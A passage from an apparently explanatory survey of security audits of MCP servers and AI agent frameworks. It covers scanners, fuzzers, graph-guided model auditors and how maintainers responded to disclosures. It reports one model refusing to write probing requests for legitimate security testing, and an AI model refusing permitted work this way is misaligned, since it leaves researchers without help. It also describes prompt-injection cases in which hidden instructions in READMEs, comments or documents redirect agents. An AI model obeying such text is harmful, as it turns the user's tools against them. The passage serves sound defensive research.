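2. **Find the tool.** An alert gives a file and a line, but an agent calls tools by name. A second set of queries lists where each function begins and ends and picks the smallest one that contains the start of the path. These queries also trace the path again as a check.
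3. **Watch the sinks.** The system starts the server in an isolated environment and attaches a recorder to each sink from step 1. Whenever the server calls one of these functions, the recorder notes the arguments.
4. **Try to reach the sink.** A language model writes requests for an agent connected to the server and revises them in light of what the recorders show.
5. **Judge the evidence.** In the large scan, a flaw counted only if the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink, and the operation had an observable effect.

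When Sun and colleagues removed the second step, the system triggered flaws in 85 of their 130 vulnerable test servers, compared with 120 for the full version.

They applied VIPER-MCP to 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time of writing. One was in lanhu-mcp, a server with about 1,700 stars. A tool there takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses that number in a file path. The developer expected digits, but the code never checked for them, so the "number" could be a path to some other file. In invented code, the mistake and its repair look like this:

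```python
folder = MESSAGES / project_id             # Flawed: the text may contain a path
folder = MESSAGES / str(int(project_id))   # Repaired: only a whole number passes
```

### Does it really miss only 7.7%?

In the test that also included Cisco's scanner, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%). MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers without reading their code, flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the benign ones, so it was worse than random guessing at telling them apart.

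However, VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130, so it was almost certain to do well on those. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

Sun and colleagues' explanation supports this reading. They attribute the misses to classes of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection and code injection. It can't have discovered flaws in those classes itself, so the misses must be among the 63 servers with flaws that other people had reported.

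By that account, the system missed nothing in the three classes it covers. This was easier to achieve because all 63 servers ran successfully in the researchers' environment. Servers outside the test may need a database, an account or a paid service before they do anything.

The result also depends on which language models are used. The main test used GPT-5.4. A separate comparison tried different combinations of five smaller or older models for writing the requests and judging the results. The best combination triggered flaws in 88 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in those roles, the count never exceeded two because the model refused to write requests that probe for flaws. A low number of confirmed flaws can therefore result from a model's refusals as well as from sound code.

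### Why there are so few confirmed flaws

Sun and colleagues found 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories, while Kumar and colleagues raised alerts in 86% of the repositories they scanned. Correcting for the 16% miss rate seen in the test would raise 106 only to about 126, so missed flaws of that kind can't explain the gap. Several other differences between the studies probably matter more.

VIPER-MCP covers three vulnerability classes. It doesn't look for missing authentication or authorization, which together account for almost half of Kumar and colleagues' alerts. It also leaves out tools meant to run commands, on the grounds that using them as intended is not an exploit.

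The standard of proof is much higher too. A real path from an argument to a sink doesn't count unless the system can start the server and get an agent to follow the whole path. This is often difficult because models clean up the values they pass to tools. In one case the agent kept replacing a suspicious project number with an ordinary one, and in another it escaped the quotation marks in a file path. These changes hide the flaw without fixing it, because a different model might pass the value on unchanged, and an outsider who can call the server directly doesn't need a model.

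The samples also differ. Kumar and colleagues studied servers with more than 100 stars, while Sun and colleagues took nearly every Python, TypeScript and JavaScript server they could find. Many of those are probably small experiments with few tools.

Sun and colleagues don't report how many alerts the first step produced or how many servers failed to start, so the share of alerts that were confirmed as flaws is unknown. For the same reason, the lack of a confirmed flaw in a server is poor evidence that it is safe.

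VIPER-MCP took about 15 minutes per server on average, nearly all of it in the later steps. At that rate, scanning 39,884 servers would take one machine about 14 months, though running many machines in parallel would shorten this.

### 253 flaws in 273 servers

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) report a far higher rate in *ToFu*. They tested 273 open-source MCP servers, which together provide 3,405 tools, and found 253 verified flaws affecting 343 tools in 118 of the servers (43%). The affected tools outnumber the flaws, presumably because several tools can share the same faulty code.

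The system, also called ToFu, calls the tools directly instead of persuading an agent to do so. It treats every argument as hostile and leaves open how an attacker would supply it. The researchers justify this approach with an experiment on six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. When a model repeated text formatted as a tool call, the framework carried out the call, so a well-formed call is no evidence that the model or the user meant to make it.

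ToFu uses *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool may read a forbidden file and return its contents without crashing. ToFu therefore uses the tool's own description to determine what counts as a failure.

Suppose a tool's description defines its `path` argument as a file within the workspace. A language model reads the description and selects checks from a collection of 74, in this case those for paths that lead outside a folder. It also suggests initial inputs, which a fuzzer called Atheris then varies while keeping them valid for the tool.

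If ToFu can run the tool's code in its own process, it records the files the tool opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Opening a file outside the workspace is a violation, whether or not the tool reports an error. If the code isn't visible, ToFu checks whether the tool accepts an input it should reject. ToFu doesn't use the language model to decide whether a violation occurred.

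Testing whether a tool's code does what its description says is a better use of descriptions than judging a server by them. But ToFu has less to check when a description is vague, and a careless developer may well write a vague one.

Direct testing probably explains much of the difference between ToFu's results and VIPER-MCP's. ToFu also covers more kinds of flaw, including text that forges entries in a log file, and the servers it tested are fairly large, averaging more than 12 tools each. About 10% of the tools had a flaw, a lower rate than for servers.

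According to the news report *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026), the study shows tools breaking their stated rules but doesn't confirm that every affected installation can be exploited. Whether an attacker can reach a faulty tool depends on who is allowed to call it, what the agent reads and what else protects the machine.

### What only a running server reveals

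Source code doesn't show whether an operator has put a login in front of a server, which version is running or what the machine can reach. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and found 640 servers on the public internet that answered as MCP servers should. Padilla actively tested 414 of them and, after checking the serious results by hand, reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers.

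The automated tests had flagged many more problems, including possible command injection in 38 servers, SSRF in 29 and exposed tokens in 18. These counts are less certain than the 68 vulnerabilities because they rest on signs such as slow responses and error messages. Padilla describes them as estimates.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, though some of these may have required an API key instead. Only one round of measurement counted the servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). An auditor can check whether a credential is required by sending a single request to the running server, but can't tell from an alert about missing authentication in its repository.

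Padilla also counted 687 tools for running shell commands without a login. The count is based on the tools' names, such as `run_command`, and descriptions, so some may be more limited than they sound. Still, a stranger who can call a working one doesn't need to find an injection flaw, since the tool runs commands by design.

The SSRF example shows that remote tests can be hard to interpret. Padilla gave the address of Amazon's metadata service to `fetch_url`, a tool in a document-processing server named epwforge. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, its credentials. But a metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so the connection could have timed out instead. The tool did accept any address, which is a flaw in itself, and the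 maintainer fixed it with a list of permitted domains.

The set of live servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that responded on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. A vulnerable server that disappears isn't necessarily fixed, because its operator may have moved it or switched it off.

Testing over the internet misses every server that runs only on a user's own machine, and Padilla suggests these may be the majority. An operator can combine both approaches by scanning the source code and then testing a private copy of the server that has the same login, network rules and account permissions as the real one.

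The studies' results depend heavily on what each one counts:

| Study | Sample | Method | What counts as a finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Auditable Agents* | 6 agent projects | Static analysis | An alert | 617 alerts |
| *Auditable Agents* | OpenClaw | Static analysis, then automated sorting | An alert that survives the sorting | 65 of 680 alerts |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python MCP servers | Static analysis with up to three scanners | An alert matched to a CWE type | 15,962 alerts in 191 servers |
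| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 MCP server repositories | AI analysis and manual review | A flaw judged exploitable | 4.1% of the flaws identified by AI |
| *Agent Smith in Action* | 10,121 MCP servers | AI-assisted code analysis | A report that predicts a specific effect | 27,123 reports; 124 of 150 reproduced |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 MCP server repositories | Static analysis, then attacks through an agent | An attack with an observable effect | 106 flaws |
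| Ananto and colleagues | 273 MCP servers | Fuzzing of tool arguments | A verified breach of a tool's stated rules | 253 flaws in 118 servers |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet | Remote testing | A manually verified vulnerability | 68 vulnerabilities |

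## What do people and language models find by reading the code, and what do maintainers do about it?

People who read the code find flaws that scanners tend to miss, such as a check that guards one route into a program but not another, or two flaws that are much worse together than apart. Language models have begun to find some of these too, if they have a map of the program and a way to test suspected flaws. Maintainers fixed many of the flaws described below, some within hours and others after more than three months. In a few cases they denied the flaw existed.

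### A manual audit, step by step

LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, saves an agent's state at each step through a *checkpointer*, a component that writes the state to a database. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in these checkpointers. They illustrate the usual steps of a manual audit:

1. Map where outside data enters and what the program is allowed to do. LangGraph's `get_state_history()` looks up earlier states and accepts a filter, such as a user's name. If an application lets its users write the filter, outside data enters there, on a server that may hold keys and customer data.
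2. List the sinks. Two matter here, namely the database query and the code that turns saved data back into Python objects.
3. Trace each sink back to its sources. The query contains the filter's keys and values, both of which a user may control. The second sink gets its data from the rows that the query returns.
4. Check each guard. The checkpointer passed the filter's values to the database as bound parameters, but it pasted the keys into the SQL. The code that rebuilds objects had `pickle` turned off by default. However, it also accepted MessagePack, a compact binary format, with an extension that could import any Python module and call a function in it.
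5. Confirm the flaw in an isolated copy, with a harmless test value and no real keys or data.
6. Report it privately, with a demonstration that the maintainers can run. Check Point reported all three flaws on November 19, 2025.

An attacker could combine the first two flaws to execute code remotely. SQL injection let the attacker add a row that wasn't in the database to the query's results, and the checkpointer then rebuilt whatever objects that row described. The third flaw was the same injection mistake in the checkpointer for Redis, another database.

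This invented function shows the injection mistake and its repair:

```python
FIELDS = {"author", "topic"}

def find_notes(filters: dict) -> list:
    """Return the notes that match every filter."""
    if not filters.keys() <= FIELDS:         # The flawed version
        raise ValueError("unknown field")    # lacks these two lines
    where = "".join(f" AND {field} = ?" for field in filters)
    query = "SELECT * FROM notes WHERE 1 = 1" + where
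    return db.execute(query, list(filters.values())).fetchall()
```

The field names become part of the SQL, though the query looks safe at a glance because it binds the values with question marks. A database can't bind column names the same way, so the fix is to accept only names on a short list.

A rule-based scanner might have flagged LangGraph's query and perhaps the line that imports modules. It probably would not have connected the two, because the link between them is the database's reply, which many rules treat as the program's own data. The user's filter also enters through an application that someone else wrote, so LangGraph's repository doesn't show where the filter comes from.

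Porat's team found a subtler problem in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers, which pasted numbers such as a row limit into their queries. These parameters had integer type hints, but Python doesn't enforce type hints, so text could end up in the queries instead.

Most LangGraph users were probably not exposed, although the package has more than 50 million downloads a month. The attack only worked on self-hosted applications that used the SQLite or Redis checkpointer and passed user-supplied filters to `get_state_history()`. LangChain's managed service runs on PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable.

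### Flaws that need no vulnerable tool

The LangGraph work was part of a larger audit that Porat and Shahar Tal presented at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, counts 11 vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal counts 21 reported findings and 12 CVE numbers. His figures seem to cover the whole project, including work on Cloudflare's software that he and Porat presented in a separate talk.

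The auditors concentrated on the frameworks' core code because a flaw there can affect every agent built on it, whatever tools the agent has. They mostly found old kinds of mistake:

- LangChain stored pieces of data and later turned them back into objects. An attacker could get an agent to store something that looked harmless and so choose which Python class LangChain would create. According to Tal, this put any agent that relied on LangChain at risk.
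- Microsoft Agent Framework had a similar flaw in its saved checkpoints. Callahan writes that one user could plant hostile data, which would run as code when another user rewound a session.
- CrewAI used a PDF library with a vulnerable parser that, in Tal's telling, had been around since 2005. CrewAI's developers only wanted the text of a document, but the library's text function also processed images, fonts and compressed data.
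- Google's ADK included a development assistant that outsiders could use to run code without logging in, according to Callahan. The assistant's web interface was missing from the list of applications, but it still answered requests.

A scan of CrewAI's own code would show an ordinary call that extracts text from a file. A tool that compares dependencies with published advisories could catch the parser's flaw only if somebody had already reported it. The Microsoft flaw is also hard to find, because data planted in one person's session runs in another's, so a test with a single user might never trigger it.

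### Checks that guard only one route

*What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* describes a month of work by Lusk, a researcher new to the field. (The post is dated April 2025, but 2026 is more likely because it covers OpenClaw, a newer project.) For each security check in a framework, Lusk looked at whether it was present everywhere the same data could enter. Most of the findings were missing checks rather than faulty ones.

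Visual editors often caused the problem. An editor might let users connect only certain components or enter only approved addresses, while the engine underneath accepted anything. An attacker could then skip the editor by calling the engine's API or importing a prepared file. Here is an invented example:

```python
def save_from_editor(flow: dict):
    check_addresses(flow)
    engine.store(flow)

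def import_from_file(text: str):
    engine.store(json.loads(text))    # Flawed: nothing checks the addresses
```

The fix is to move `check_addresses` into `engine.store`, so that every route runs it, including any that developers add later. Web developers have long known not to rely on checks in the browser. Agents make this mistake easier to exploit, because a misled model may write input that the editor would never produce.

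Neither function contains an obviously dangerous call, so a scanner that looks for risky patterns has nothing to match in `import_from_file`. Only comparing it with the neighboring function shows that something is missing. ClawAudit suggests automating this kind of comparison for authorization checks.

Lusk filed 18 advisories. SSRF was the most common class, followed by authorization gaps, such as blocklists that covered only some paths to credentials. The rest included path traversal, missing authentication and unsafe deserialization. Two of the OpenClaw findings came from reading the project's recent security fixes and looking for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code.

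The audit found no flaws in two of the nine frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw. This is poor evidence that CrewAI is safe, because other researchers found several flaws in it. If the audit took place in April 2026, CrewAI's SSRF fix was also still incomplete at the time.

IronClaw reimplements OpenClaw's design in the programming language Rust, and Lusk credits the language for the clean result. Rust may have helped, but it is best known for preventing memory errors, and Lusk's main findings were other kinds of flaws. IronClaw's developers could also learn from OpenClaw's mistakes.

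### Giving a language model a map

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, present a system that automates much of this work. A model that reads a large repository file by file can easily lose track of how the parts fit together, so AgentLens first builds a graph of the program and then uses the model to test particular routes through it:

1. It parses the code and records the components, such as tools, model interfaces and memory, and how they call one another and pass data.
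2. It attaches suspected weaknesses to the components. Some come from public reports about similar components in other software. Others come from Claude Code, a coding agent, which searches the program with ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's risks for agents. AgentLens also attaches the program's guards to the components that they protect.
3. It searches the graph for paths from an entry point to a sensitive operation and removes those that duplicate one another.
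4. For each remaining path, a model writes a test input and a realistic task of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens runs the agent with its own defenses on and checks for a violation that the researchers defined in advance. Security experts then review the result.

One weakness in Aider, a coding agent, shows why the map helps. In one of Aider's modes, one model plans a change and another edits the code. An argument in the call between them turns off a check on the planning model's output. The argument looks minor by itself, but it matters if the planning model has read a stranger's README file.

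If there isn't time to test every path, AgentLens ranks them with this formula:

priority = 0.7 × (severity ÷ highest severity) − 0.3 × (length ÷ greatest length)

Severity is the sum of the scores of all weaknesses on the path. Suppose the highest severity is 20 and the longest path has 8 components. A path with severity 18 and length 6 scores 0.63 − 0.225 = 0.405. A path with severity 12 and length 2 scores 0.42 − 0.075 = 0.345, so the longer but more severe path goes first. Lv and colleagues tested every path in their experiments, so the ranking didn't affect how many flaws they found:

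| Agent | Lines of code | Suspect components | Paths | Confirmed flaws | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |

In total, 535 suspect components led to 70 paths and 44 confirmed flaws. Goose had by far the most suspect components, mainly because its tools accept outside values without enough checking, but it had no more paths than MetaGPT.

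To measure recall, Lv and colleagues collected 20 publicly known flaws in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them (75%) and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found none in one run on its own and two in each of two others. These low scores make it unlikely that the model remembered the flaws from its training data.

The 75% recall is based on only 20 flaws, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The researchers also chose flaws with clear consequences that they could reproduce on Linux, which suits a system that confirms flaws by triggering them. Still, the result is better evidence of detection than the similar figure for ClawAudit's rules, which got credit for any alarm in a file that the repair changed.

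Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools, the fuzzer AgentFuzz and the scanner Agent Audit, and checked all the reports by hand. In Langflow, AgentLens found 11 real flaws, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files. AgentFuzz traced 171 chains of calls in Aider, but none of its 30 test messages reached a sink.

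Twelve of the 44 flaws have public CVE numbers. Judging by their descriptions, six of these involve hostile text that changes what the model writes or does, such as instructions hidden in a README, in code comments or in an MCP server's reply. These six are closer to prompt injection than to a handler that mishandles a value, although most are recorded as code injection. In two cases, an attacker's "coding standard" led an agent to write insecure database code. The Aider case is recorded as SQL injection and the MetaGPT case as code injection.

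Other flaws on the list are ordinary coding mistakes. MetaGPT could read files outside its workspace, and Roo-Code could patch files outside its workspace.

### Rules in plain language

A model can also audit code without such a graph. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from the Chinese company Tencent. One part audits MCP servers in three stages. A model first studies the project, then searches the code for flaws, and finally reviews its findings to remove false alarms. The model can open files, follow a call from one file to the next and search the repository for suspicious text. When its notes grow too long for its input, the program replaces the older ones with a summary.

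Its rules are instructions in ordinary language. Each one defines a flaw, lists the signs of it in code and states when not to report it. A rule for SSRF in this style, invented here, might read:

> Report a tool if the caller can choose which host the server contacts. Do not report it if the operator sets the host in the configuration, or if the code connects only to an address it has checked.

Such a rule doesn't depend on a variable being called `url` or a guard being called `validate_url`. Relying on names like these often caused errors in ClawAudit's rules. But the model has to apply the rule sensibly. Yang and colleagues write that over-reporting is the main failure of auditors like theirs, so much of each rule lists what not to report.

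One exclusion goes too far for some agents. The auditor reports only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, and drops or downgrades those that require local access. Applied strictly, this could hide a flaw in an MCP server that runs on a laptop and accepts calls only from the user's agent. No outsider can connect to that server, but a web page that the agent reads may still influence the arguments it receives. (The ten built-in rules for source code include command injection and hard-coded secrets, but none is specifically for SSRF.)

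When the auditor can't see a live server's code, it calls the server's tools and judges only the responses. If it sends a test value to a database tool, a reply that contains the database's contents is evidence of a flaw, but the test value itself and a reply that only repeats it are not.

The auditor is an agent that reads untrusted text, so a comment in the code might contain instructions to ignore a flaw or declare the audit finished. The developers instruct the model to treat everything it reads as data, and they built the surrounding program so that a tool's output can't add tasks or end the scan. The file-reading tool also rejects paths outside the repository.

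These measures are sensible, but the auditor also has a shell tool, mainly for searching files. A path check in another tool doesn't limit the shell, so unless something else confines it, a misled model could use it to read files elsewhere on the machine. Anyone who runs an auditor like this should put it in a container that holds no keys except the one for the model.

Yang and colleagues explain the design in detail but give no detection rates in their chapter on MCP servers, so it's hard to say how well the plain-language rules work on those servers.

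### Where the work goes

AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent, a fraction of the time a person would need to read 100,000 lines of code. But people had to define what would count as a violation before the run, and experts had to review the findings afterwards. Lusk reproduced each finding at least three times before reporting it.

Confirming flaws automatically leaves people less to review. AgentLens left its reviewers roughly nine confirmed flaws per agent, whereas ClawAudit's Semgrep rules left thousands of alarms on OpenClaw. The counts come from different programs, but the gap is large enough to matter.

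After a finding is confirmed, the maintainer still has to decide whether the behavior breaks a promise, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, release it and tell users. In the interview with Claroty, Tal accepts that models now find and fix flaws quickly in some projects, but says this takes a lot of attention from human maintainers. Tal expects most important projects to take one to three years to start working this way, and had seen almost no sign of it in the ones Check Point audited.

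### How maintainers responded

Tal says that most of the flaws were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check or correcting a calculation. Even so, the responses varied widely:

| Project and finding | Reported by | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw, three flaws | Lusk | Fixed within hours |
| LangGraph, SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | Porat | Fixed after 21 days |
| LangGraph, injection in the Redis checkpointer | Porat | Fixed after 93 days |
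| LangGraph, unsafe deserialization | Porat | Fixed after 106 days |
| LangGraph, another finding | Lusk | Closed as "by design" |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, unsafe deserialization | Porat and Tal | Fixed, with a $10,000 reward but no CVE number |
| Google ADK, code execution without a login | Porat and Tal | Rejected at first, then partly fixed, with a $3,133.70 reward but no CVE number |
| Cloudflare Workers, two critical flaws | Porat and Tal | Fixed, with a reward but no CVE number or advisory |

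Maintainers had accepted and patched six of Lusk's 18 advisories by the time the post appeared. They had closed two as disputed or as intended behavior, and seven were still in the private disclosure period. The post doesn't account for the other three.

It made sense for LangChain to fix the SQL injection first. That broke the chain of attack, as Porat notes, and made the unsafe deserialization much harder to reach. But the deserialization flaw remained a danger for another 85 days wherever an attacker had some other way to alter the saved data.

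The delay for Redis is harder to defend. The SQLite fix became public on December 10, 2025, and the Redis checkpointer had the same mistake until February 20, 2026. For those 72 days, anyone who read the first fix and looked for similar code could have found the second flaw, which is how Lusk found two of the flaws in OpenClaw. A maintainer who repairs one flaw should therefore search for its siblings before publishing the fix. (The repaired versions are langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 and langgraph 1.0.10.)

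Microsoft made the most thorough repair by replacing the framework's whole method of saving and restoring objects, rather than adding a check. That was easier because the framework hadn't reached general release, so fewer people depended on the old format.

A maintainer can accept and fix a flaw yet still leave some users exposed, as happened with Cloudflare. The flaws let one customer's code read other customers' secrets on a shared machine. Cloudflare told the researchers that its policy was not to issue CVE numbers or advisories for the project. It can update its own servers, but it also distributes the affected software for people to run themselves. Someone who stayed on a version from January 2026 would get no warning from tools that compare installed packages with published advisories. Tal says the release notes don't mention the flaws either.

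### Flaw or intended behavior?

Maintainers reject some reports because they consider the behavior intended. Lusk at first disagreed when LangGraph closed a finding as "by design", but later understood the maintainers' reasoning and considered it legitimate when the documentation describes the behavior.

As with tools meant to run code, maintainers have a good case for rejecting a report if the feature works as documented and only trusted people can reach it. OpenClaw's developers deliberately chose to trust installed plugins, so a report that a plugin can read the user's files describes their design decision, however risky it may seem. Their case for rejecting it would be weaker if a stranger could install the plugin.

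Google's ADK seems to be on the other side of that line. Its development assistant, which runs code, is useful on a developer's own machine. According to Callahan, however, the standard command for deploying an ADK application to Google's cloud also published the assistant, still without a login, which exposed API keys and cloud accounts. Running a deployment command doesn't mean agreeing to let strangers run code on the server. Callahan's account is second-hand and doesn't include Google's reasons for rejecting the report, so it may leave out an argument for Google's position.

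NVD's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* describes a very similar flaw in ADK, where code injection and missing authentication let an outsider run code on the server. The record lists 1.28.1 and 2.0.0a2 as the fixed versions. Callahan writes that Check Point's finding received no CVE number, so the record may concern a different flaw.

Prompt injection causes the same kind of dispute. Lusk tested LlamaIndex, a library that lets agents search documents, by adding one document with hidden instructions to an index of harmless ones. The instructions made the agent choose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of cases when it received the documents' raw text, but had no measurable effect when a summarizing step came first. Lusk didn't report this as a vulnerability because LlamaIndex's security policy excludes prompt injection.

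That policy is defensible, since the library can't make a model immune to hostile text. But the documentation doesn't mention the difference between the two kinds of search, which developers choosing between them would want to know. Policies like this also affect which flaws are publicly recorded. If the same exclusion had covered Aider, MetaGPT and Roo-Code, half of AgentLens's 12 CVE numbers might not exist, even though the programs would behave the same.

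Operators would benefit more from knowing when a feature is unsafe than from knowing which side won such an argument. Maintainers can publish those conditions, for example that nobody should expose the ADK assistant to the internet, without conceding that the feature is a flaw.

### From disclosure to attack

Attackers may start looking for a flaw within hours of its disclosure. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that the security company Sysdig saw a scanner probe one of its decoy servers for a flaw in PraisonAI 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed. SecureW2 calls this the fastest case on record for an AI framework.

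The decoy server recorded a probe rather than a successful attack, although SecureW2's introduction describes the flaw as "exploited in under four hours". One case also doesn't show how quickly attackers usually react. Still, an operator who installs updates once a week would have been days too late to block that first probe. SecureW2 also reports a case with no head start, in which attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, with the maximum severity score of 10, when Microsoft disclosed it.

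Private reporting gives maintainers time to prepare. Check Point published the details of the LangGraph flaws on June 11, 2026, 98 days after the last of the three fixes. But other people can still find a privately reported flaw. During heavy community research in November and December 2025, other researchers independently found both the SQLite injection and the unsafe deserialization in LangGraph, and an attacker could have done the same.
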